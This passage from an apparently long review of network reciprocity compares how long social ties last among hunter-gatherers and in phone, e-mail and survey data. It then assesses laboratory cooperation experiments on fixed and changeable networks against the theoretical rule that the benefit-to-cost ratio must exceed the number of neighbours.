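How often the Hadza update their strategies also depends on what counts as a strategy. They might all follow one unchanging rule, such as giving about as much as the people around them do. They would then seem to update constantly in a model where each individual is either a cooperator or a defector, but would not have updated at all in a model that includes the rule itself as a strategy.

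Short stays may make some forms of cooperation harder. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, in camps whose membership changed less. They used records of actual sharing and two experimental games. *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* reports that before the Ache of Paraguay settled in the 1970s, the membership of their bands was stable over months but not years.

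Moving to another camp need not end a friendship, though. Hunter-gatherers live in households, clusters of households, camps and groups of camps, and *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes how families moving between camps keep these groups connected. Two Hadza friends may live apart for one season and together in the next. A network of campmates therefore changes faster than a network of friends would, so the 21.9 per cent is probably a poor guide to how long friendships last.

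### Phone calls, e-mails and close friends

Data from large societies cover far more people, but mostly record contact rather than help. Hidalgo and Rodriguez-Sickert (2007), in *The Dynamics of a Mobile Phone Network*, studied a year of calls among nearly two million customers of one phone company. They used ten 15-day samples and counted a tie as present in a sample if there was a call between the two people. Most ties appeared in either nearly all the samples or very few. The researchers interpret this as a stable core of contacts surrounded by a changing periphery.

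Less than 40 per cent of ties were still present after 15 days, but more than 20 per cent were present after a year. Ties in which both people had called each other were more likely to persist.

| | Present after one month | Present after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ties with calls in both directions | 70% | 43% |
| Ties picked at random | 35% | 20% |

A single rate of loss cannot produce these numbers, because if 65 per cent of random ties ended each month, almost none would be left after a year. A mixture fits much better, with about 37 per cent of ties lasting 20 months on average and the rest ending within two weeks. It also matches the observed share of ties remaining after 15 days.

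After the first month, ties with calls in both directions ended at almost the same rate as random ties, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about 23 months. But a larger share of them, nearly three quarters, were of the lasting kind, so calls in both directions are a good sign that a tie will last.

*Predictors of short-term decay of cell phone contacts (2011)* also finds that frequent and recent calls are the strongest signs of a lasting tie. A new tie with few calls could still survive, at least in the short term, if both people had called recently.

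The people in the core change more than the pattern suggests. Saramäki and colleagues followed the calls of 24 students as they left school. For the 20 people each student called most, the overlap between successive half-years was 0.36 and 0.44. For the top five it was 0.39 both times, so the students' closest contacts were no more stable than the top 20. An overlap of 0.39 means that 56 per cent of the top five were still in the top five half a year later.

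Much of this turnover came from existing contacts changing rank. In the third half-year, about 44 per cent of the top five had not been in the previous top five, but only 12 per cent were people the student had never called before. Most of the other newcomers had moved up from lower ranks. A fixed network that included weak as well as strong ties would contain most of these pairs but give some of them the wrong strength.

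*Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks* (Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2016) analysed e-mail in an organisation with more than 1,000 people from 2007 to 2010, counting only pairs who exchanged at least 12 e-mails a year. The distribution of tie strengths barely changed over the four years, but individual ties changed so irregularly that a machine-learning method using many properties of the network predicted the changes no better than using the average change as the prediction.

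In a given year, 58 per cent of people exchanged more than three quarters of their e-mails with contacts from the year before, while 17 per cent exchanged more than half with new contacts. Some new contacts were unavoidable, because the number of people in the network grew by about 40 per cent over the period. These figures measure shares of e-mails rather than ties, so someone could lose many minor contacts and still be among the 58 per cent.

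Surveys cover longer periods, and researchers can use them to ask people directly about their close relationships. The Dutch sociologist Gerald Mollenhorst surveyed 1,007 people aged 18 to 65 and interviewed 604 of them again seven years later. According to Live Science, they had replaced about half of their close friends, but their networks had stayed about the same size. *Changes in personal relationships (2014)* reports the same pattern for the people Dutch respondents confided in or turned to for practical help.

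*Changes in personal relationships* found that many relationships ended because people no longer had opportunities to meet, for example at work, in a sports club or in the neighbourhood. Losing touch this way is closer to imposed change than to partner choice. If friends mostly drift apart when one of them changes jobs, the calculation for random turnover is a better guide than the models in which cooperators drop defectors. But the survey could not record which partners people would have dropped if those partners had stopped helping.

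Turnover can also speed up suddenly. *Social ties in old age* found that older adults' networks changed more during the COVID-19 pandemic than before it. A rate measured in quiet years may therefore understate the long-term average. Similarly, the Tsimane counts would have been different without the flood.

### Strong and weak ties, measured in updates

The table converts the Dutch and phone figures into relative tie lifetimes. If the rate of loss is constant, losing half of one's close friends in seven years corresponds to an average tie lifetime of about 10 years, the same as in the opening example. The table assumes that people reconsider a habit either once a month or once a year, and the yearly rate is close to the limit from the Hadza data. The last two columns apply the earlier calculation for random turnover to people with four ties each, for whom the critical ratio would be 4 if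 ties were permanent.

| Tie | Average lifetime | Updates per tie, monthly | Updates per tie, yearly | Critical *b*/*c*, monthly | Critical *b*/*c*, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends, Netherlands | 10 years | 121 | 10 | 4.03 | 4.4 |
| Lasting phone contacts | 20 months | 20 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Brief phone contacts | under 2 weeks | under 0.5 | under 0.05 | above 10 | about 70 or more |

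A fixed network is a fair approximation for close friendships at both update speeds. It would put the critical ratio about 10 per cent too low at worst. For lasting phone contacts, it is a fair approximation only if people update often, and for brief contacts it is a poor one at either speed. None of these ties would last the 150 updates that the fixation standard requires in a population of 100, although close friendships come near that with monthly updates.

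The strength of a tie matters as well as how long it lasts. The students made between a fifth and a quarter of their calls to their most frequent contact, and 40 to 48 per cent to their top three. If help is as concentrated as calls, the lifetime of these few ties is the one to use, but none of these studies measured how people divide their help over time.

### What the records can show about cooperation

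Call and e-mail records show that two people were in contact, but not that one helped the other at a cost. There is some evidence that contact and costly help go together. Saramäki and colleagues found that students called people more often when they felt closer to them and had seen them more recently. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* reports a direct test of costly help in a research unit at Oxford. Seventeen people held a painful squat against a wall, earning a penny a second for themselves or for a named colleague. They held it longer for colleagues they were closer to, and longer still when the colleague reported an equally strong tie. Ten of them held it longer for at least one colleague than for themselves.

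That study looked at one small group at a single point in time. It suggests that a record of strong ties includes many of the relationships in which people help each other, but it cannot show whether help stops before contact does. Someone might stop helping a friend but still appear in that friend's phone records for years.

Missing contacts cause the opposite error. Calls come in bursts with long silences between them. *Temporal patterns behind the strength of persistent ties (2017)*, which examined 20,000 ties over 19 months, notes that researchers may mistake a long silence for the end of a tie. Some of the phone contacts that seemed to vanish within two weeks had probably only gone quiet. Records of one channel also miss contact through others. In a sample of over 500,000 people, *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* found little overlap between the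 people someone called and the people they texted. Hidalgo and Rodriguez-Sickert could see only calls between customers of the same company, which had about a quarter of the market.

Surveys can cover help and closeness, but the answers depend on memory and on how the question is worded. In *From Familiar Faces to New Spaces*, students recalled that 58 per cent of their contacts had dropped out of their network or joined it when they moved to university. That is an overlap of 0.42, almost twice the 0.22 that Saramäki and colleagues found in call records when students left school. The two groups of students differ, but the gap may also arise because people forget minor contacts that a phone company records. *Changes in personal relationships* advises caution when a study identifies relationships with a single question, because someone can stop being a confidant and remain a close friend.

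Two in five of the original Dutch respondents did not take part in the second interview. If they were more likely to have moved house or changed jobs than those who stayed, their friendships probably ended sooner, which would make the 10-year estimate too long.

Neither of the two field studies closest to the models measured both how long helping ties last and how often people's generosity changes. Von Rueden and colleagues recorded who helped whom over eight years, but not whether a man who helped in 2009 had since become less generous. Smith recorded people's generosity over six years, along with who lived together, but not who helped whom outside the game. Measuring both in the same people, at intervals of weeks instead of years, would give a relative tie lifetime without an assumed rate of updating.

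## Laboratory experiments: people on fixed and changeable networks

In a laboratory, researchers can set both how long ties last and how often people update their strategies, which together determine the relative tie lifetime. Participants play a game for real money with a few anonymous neighbours over a computer network, and choose again every round. Each round is therefore one strategy update per person, so a tie kept for 25 rounds lasts 25 updates. Many of these experiments compare groups that keep their neighbours with groups that play the same game but get new neighbours every round. If fixed networks support cooperation among people as the models describe, the groups that keep their neighbours should cooperate more.

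### Fixed networks that made no difference

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a four-by-four grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each round, each student chose either to cooperate with all four neighbours or to defect against all four. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. These payoffs are those of a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, plus a fixed 10 cents per game, so *b*/*c* was 3.

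Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and the researchers reshuffled the neighbours in the other ten groups every round. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent in both kinds of group and declined about equally. The students with fixed neighbours formed no stable clusters of cooperators.

A much larger experiment also found no benefit from the network. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 people from schools in Aragón, Spain. They put 625 on a grid with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with hubs, where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Simulations had suggested that hubs would especially favour cooperation, but over 51 rounds cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks. The same people then played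 59 rounds with reshuffled neighbours, and cooperation was low from the start. This comparison is weaker than Traulsen and colleagues', because the participants had already seen cooperation decline.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, varied the shape of the network instead. Groups of 24 played a public goods game on one of five fixed networks, which ranged from separate cliques to a random network. The shape had no significant effect on how much people contributed.

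### When the benefit exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, pointed out that the theory itself predicted that most such experiments would fail to sustain cooperation. The rule *b*/*c* > *k* requires a ratio above 4 on Traulsen and colleagues' grid, where the ratio was 3. Suri and Watts's players had five neighbours each, which requires a ratio above 5, but theirs was about 2.67.

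Rand and colleagues tested the rule directly. They arranged 109 participants at Yale in small rings, with one neighbour on each side and a benefit six times the cost, and had them play for 50 rounds. Cooperation stayed steady in groups that kept their positions and declined in groups that did not. The difference was significant in the second half of the game, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.039).

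They then recruited 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24, and tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a *b*/*c* of 2, 4 or 6. Each game lasted 15 rounds. Cooperation stabilised in the three combinations where *b*/*c* was larger than the number of neighbours and kept falling in the other six. Where it stabilised, cooperators had a larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling the neighbours in those three combinations made cooperation decline again.

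A higher *b*/*c* could by itself make people more cooperative, so Rand and colleagues allowed for it separately. The difference in last-round cooperation was then only just significant (p = 0.047), but the difference in clustering was still clear.

Later experiments fit the rule less well. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) set *b*/*c* at 5 for groups of 16 on the same kind of grid that Traulsen and colleagues used. Since each person had four neighbours, they expected between 45 and 60 per cent cooperation. Cooperation started at 50 per cent but fell to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds. They concluded that the rule might need revision.

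Small group size may be another explanation. Allen and colleagues' exact formula for regular networks gives a critical ratio of 7 for 16 people with four neighbours each. The table applies the formula to the experiments on such networks.

| Experiment | Group size | Neighbours | *b*/*c* | Critical *b*/*c* for that group size | Cooperation on the fixed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined as it did with reshuffling |
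| Suri and Watts, random network | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | 7.9 | No better than on other shapes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell from 50% to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.0 | Fell from about 60% to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | about 8 | 2 | 6 | about 3 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
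| Rand and colleagues, online | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |

Grujić and Lenaerts's result therefore agrees with the theory once group size is taken into account. The formula also sorts Rand and colleagues' nine combinations the same way as the simpler rule, although the margin is small for four neighbours.

The grid of 625 people remains an exception because its ratio was well above the critical value. Rand and colleagues give little weight to this result because Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once. Rand and colleagues also suspect that high-school students experiment more than older participants do.

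Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, found the opposite kind of exception. Participants played 50 rounds with two partners each. Cooperating instead of defecting cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 4, so *b*/*c* was 2. The rule requires *b*/*c* to exceed the number of neighbours, which was also 2. Yet the median participant cooperated in 38 per cent of rounds with fixed partners and in 4 per cent when partners were reshuffled.

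Reciprocity, which is separate from the clustering in the models, probably helped here. People with permanent partners can return help or withhold it, and with only two partners they can easily see how each responds. Like clustering, reciprocity needs lasting ties, but it works in a single pair, without a strategy having to spread through a network. A fixed-network model may therefore give the right prediction about people for a reason it leaves out.

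### Do people copy successful neighbours?

The models assume that people compare payoffs and tend to copy neighbours who do better. Traulsen and colleagues checked this against 5,760 decisions. At the start, 62 per cent of choices matched those of the most successful person in the neighbourhood (including the player). The share that did not match, initially 38 per cent, shrank by about 4 per cent of its value each round, which would leave it at about 16 per cent by the end.

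Even the 62 per cent figure overstates how much people copied. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that the most successful neighbour was almost always a defector. Anyone who defected, for whatever reason, therefore seemed to be copying. When the researchers randomly reassigned the neighbourhoods in the data, so that nobody could have copied anyone, the apparent rate of copying was only slightly lower.

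People's choices depended heavily on what they had just done. Those who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate if many neighbours had cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found it on both of their networks. In their experiment, the payoff differences shown on screen did not predict participants' choices.

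Grujić and Lenaerts tested whether neighbours' payoffs affect people's choices. In five groups, people saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned, and in four groups they saw only the choices. Overall cooperation was similar, but people who could see earnings were more likely to switch to the other choice when a neighbour who had made it had earned much more. Because defectors usually earned more, seeing earnings slightly reduced cooperation. Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that an emotional reaction to unequal earnings could produce the same pattern as deliberate imitation. Their results fit the models' assumption that larger payoff differences have larger effects, but not the assumption that copying accounts for nearly all changes in people's choices.

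Many changes cannot be copying, because the player's neighbours had all made the same choice as the player. In this situation, defectors in Traulsen and colleagues' student experiment, where each player had four neighbours, switched 25 per cent of the time and cooperators 28 per cent, though the cooperators' figure comes from only 45 cases. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched 14.1 per cent of the time when *b*/*c* was too low for the rule and 5.1 per cent when it was high enough. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched 16 to 17 per cent of the time in either case.

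Spontaneous switching damages clusters in much the same way as losing partners does, and the earlier calculation for random turnover gives the size of the effect. Suppose that people sometimes ignore their neighbours and choose by tossing a coin. Half of the tosses will repeat their previous choice, so a switching rate of *s* means that they toss a coin in a fraction 2*s* of their updates. Neighbours are then as alike as they would be if nobody switched spontaneously and ties lasted (1 − 2*s*)/(4*s*) updates.

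| Switching rate among like-minded neighbours | Equivalent relative tie lifetime | Critical *b*/*c*, four neighbours, large population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Permanent | 4 |
| 5.1% | 4.4 updates | 4.8 |
| 14.1% | 1.3 updates | 6.6 |
| 25–28% | 0.4 to 0.5 updates | 10 to 12 |

Rand and colleagues used a published model of random switching to estimate a critical ratio of 4.99 for a rate of 5.1 per cent, close to the 4.8 in the table. Accounting for group size might raise the required ratio above the 6 that they used, so their result for four neighbours is somewhat better than the theory predicts.

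At the switching rates that Traulsen and colleagues observed, permanent ties produce no more clustering than ties that last half an update. This would explain why reshuffling made no difference. The fixed-network rule *b*/*c* > *k* is accurate for human behaviour only if the relative tie lifetime is long and people change their choices mainly by copying. Rand and colleagues suggest that the switching rate may depend on the game, since people who rightly judge that cooperation will not benefit them have more reason to try something else.

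The rule could also hold for reasons unrelated to copying. If *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour receives *b* and pays *kc*, so it is better off than if nobody cooperated. Rand and colleagues note that the same threshold would appear if people cooperated as long as this left them no worse off than if nobody cooperated. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, simulated players learned from their own results without copying their neighbours. With two neighbours each, they cooperated more on a fixed network than on a reshuffled one when *b*/*c* was 6, but not when it was 2. The agreement between the rule and the experiments is therefore weak evidence that strategies spread as the models assume.

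### Letting people choose their partners

Some experiments let participants drop partners and find new ones. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared networks that were fixed, reshuffled at random, or changed by the players, either rarely or often. The benefit was twice the cost, and people had an average of 3.25 neighbours, so the rule predicts that cooperation will fail on a fixed network. Cooperation did decline there, and it also declined when networks were reshuffled or players could rarely change their ties. It stayed high when players could change their ties often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators.

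This is the most direct laboratory test of the fixed-network approximation. Slow partner choice led to the same decline in cooperation as no partner choice, so a fixed-network model would have been adequate there, but it would have been wrong for faster choice. At the highest rate in experiments of this kind, 30 per cent of ties per round, each tie came up for review about every three updates. That is close to the four updates in Santos and colleagues' simulations, but the simulated individuals had 30 ties each, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

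Fehl, van der Post and Semmann reached a similar conclusion in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (2011). Partner choice might work only because people know one another's reputations, so Melamed, Harrell and Simpson ran an experiment with 2,675 participants to separate the two effects, reported in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018). In later work, they cite both studies as evidence that changeable ties raise cooperation even when reputations are unavailable.

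*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) varied how often ties could change across 90 online networks with 1,529 participants and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates. When ties could change only rarely, people preferred to have many of them and kept even those to defectors. When ties could change very often, defectors attached themselves to new partners faster than cooperators could get rid of them. Cooperators could then protect themselves only by defecting, which also punishes cooperative neighbours in the many games of this kind where one choice applies to every neighbour.

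Most of the partner-choice models do not predict this decline in cooperation at high rates of partner change. In Santos and colleagues' model, for example, raising *W* only helps cooperators. Pacheco and colleagues' model does include the cause, which is that a defector who can quickly replace lost partners loses little when others leave. A fixed network therefore underestimates cooperation most when partners change at an intermediate rate.

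Partner choice also changes how people update their strategies. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013, *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*) found that both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours on fairly fixed networks. On more changeable networks, defection still spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people who switched were trying to attract new partners. The models usually keep the update rule the same and vary only how fast ties change. If people copy less when ties are easier to change, relative tie lifetime cannot capture the whole difference between fixed and changing networks.

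Letting people choose where to be promotes cooperation less than letting them choose partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move about on a grid with empty spaces. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because those at the edges stopped tolerating neighbouring defectors. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation.

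*Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* uses a public goods game on a network that players can rewire, and links how long people take to decide to their later choices about helping and ties.

### Ties that people cannot break

In real networks, people can easily drop some ties but not others, such as those to relatives or colleagues. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, studied such mixtures with 334 students in 20 networks of 12 to 24 people. Cooperating cost 50 units and gave the partner 100. Participants had a little over four ties on average and, unlike in most of the experiments above, could cooperate with one partner and defect against another.

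Everyone played 12 rounds on each of three networks, in random order. On the fixed network, no tie could change. On the dynamic network, each person could drop one partner after every third round and propose a tie to someone else, who could refuse. On the mixed network, a randomly chosen half of the ties could be dropped, and participants knew which ones. In half the networks, people choosing a new partner could see how often each candidate had cooperated.

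| Network | Cooperation in the last three rounds, no reputations | Cooperation in the last three rounds, with reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 92% | 98% |
| Mixed | 86% | 90% |
| Fixed | 70% | 73% |

On the mixed network, people cooperated in 88.5 per cent of their choices with partners they could drop and 81.1 per cent with partners they could not. The odds of cooperating with partners they could not drop were about 1.8 times as high as on the fully fixed network, even though the ties were equally permanent.

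Cooperation rose in the round after each opportunity to change partners, even towards partners who could not leave. Reputation does not explain this spill-over, because the effect was just as strong where people could not see past behaviour. People who had just been dropped by a partner were especially likely to cooperate with all their remaining partners in the next round. Being dropped two or more rounds earlier had no detectable effect, so the improvement may depend on frequent opportunities to change partners.

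This complicates representing a partly stable society by its lasting ties. A network of close friends may change slowly enough to count as fixed, but how friends treat each other can depend on how easily they lose and replace other partners. A model that includes only the lasting ties would predict too little cooperation on them. Including every tie and treating them all as permanent would also be a mistake, because it leaves out the changes that encourage people to cooperate.

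In the standard models, each individual has a single strategy, so anyone who cooperates with one partner cooperates with all, and spill-over is automatic. Harrell and colleagues' participants could treat partners differently, but they still carried over most of their cooperation. But the odds that they would cooperate with a partner were about 25 times as high if that partner had cooperated in the previous round. This reciprocity may be why cooperation on their fixed networks was around 70 per cent, even though *b*/*c* was only 2 and the rule would require more than 4.

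### What an hour with strangers leaves out

Harrell and colleagues' sessions lasted about 75 minutes, and Grujić and Lenaerts fitted 50 rounds into less than an hour. Participants therefore made about one decision a minute, with strangers they knew only as positions on a screen or letters of the alphabet. An experimenter can give such ties the same relative lifetime as a friendship of several years, but cannot give them its shared history. A participant who loses a partner loses a few points and can often find another partner within a few rounds, whereas a close friend may take years to replace.

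These games are also too short to test the fixation standard. Under weak selection, a strategy needs about 24 updates per individual to take over a group of 16 with four neighbours each, roughly the length of Traulsen and colleagues' game. A network of 625 would need about 940 rounds, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' participants played only 51 with fixed neighbours. Even in longer games, no strategy would take over permanently, because participants switch spontaneously so often.

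The experiments provide evidence about how people revise their own choices, but not about inherited strategies, because nobody is born, dies or moves away during a session. In Rand and colleagues' online games, an average of about 1.4 participants per group dropped out, and the researchers connected the people on either side of each gap. No newcomer arrived with a parent's strategy or took over anyone's ties.

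The researchers also decide how fast ties change, so their results cannot show how often people outside the laboratory review their partners. The experiments tested imposed change only at its extremes, with groups either keeping all their neighbours or having them reshuffled every round. None had ties end at random after, say, 5 or 20 rounds. For ties that last that long, the calculation for random turnover predicts that cooperation needs only a slightly larger benefit than on a fixed network. Testing this would need many groups, because the predicted difference is small and spontaneous switching would obscure it.
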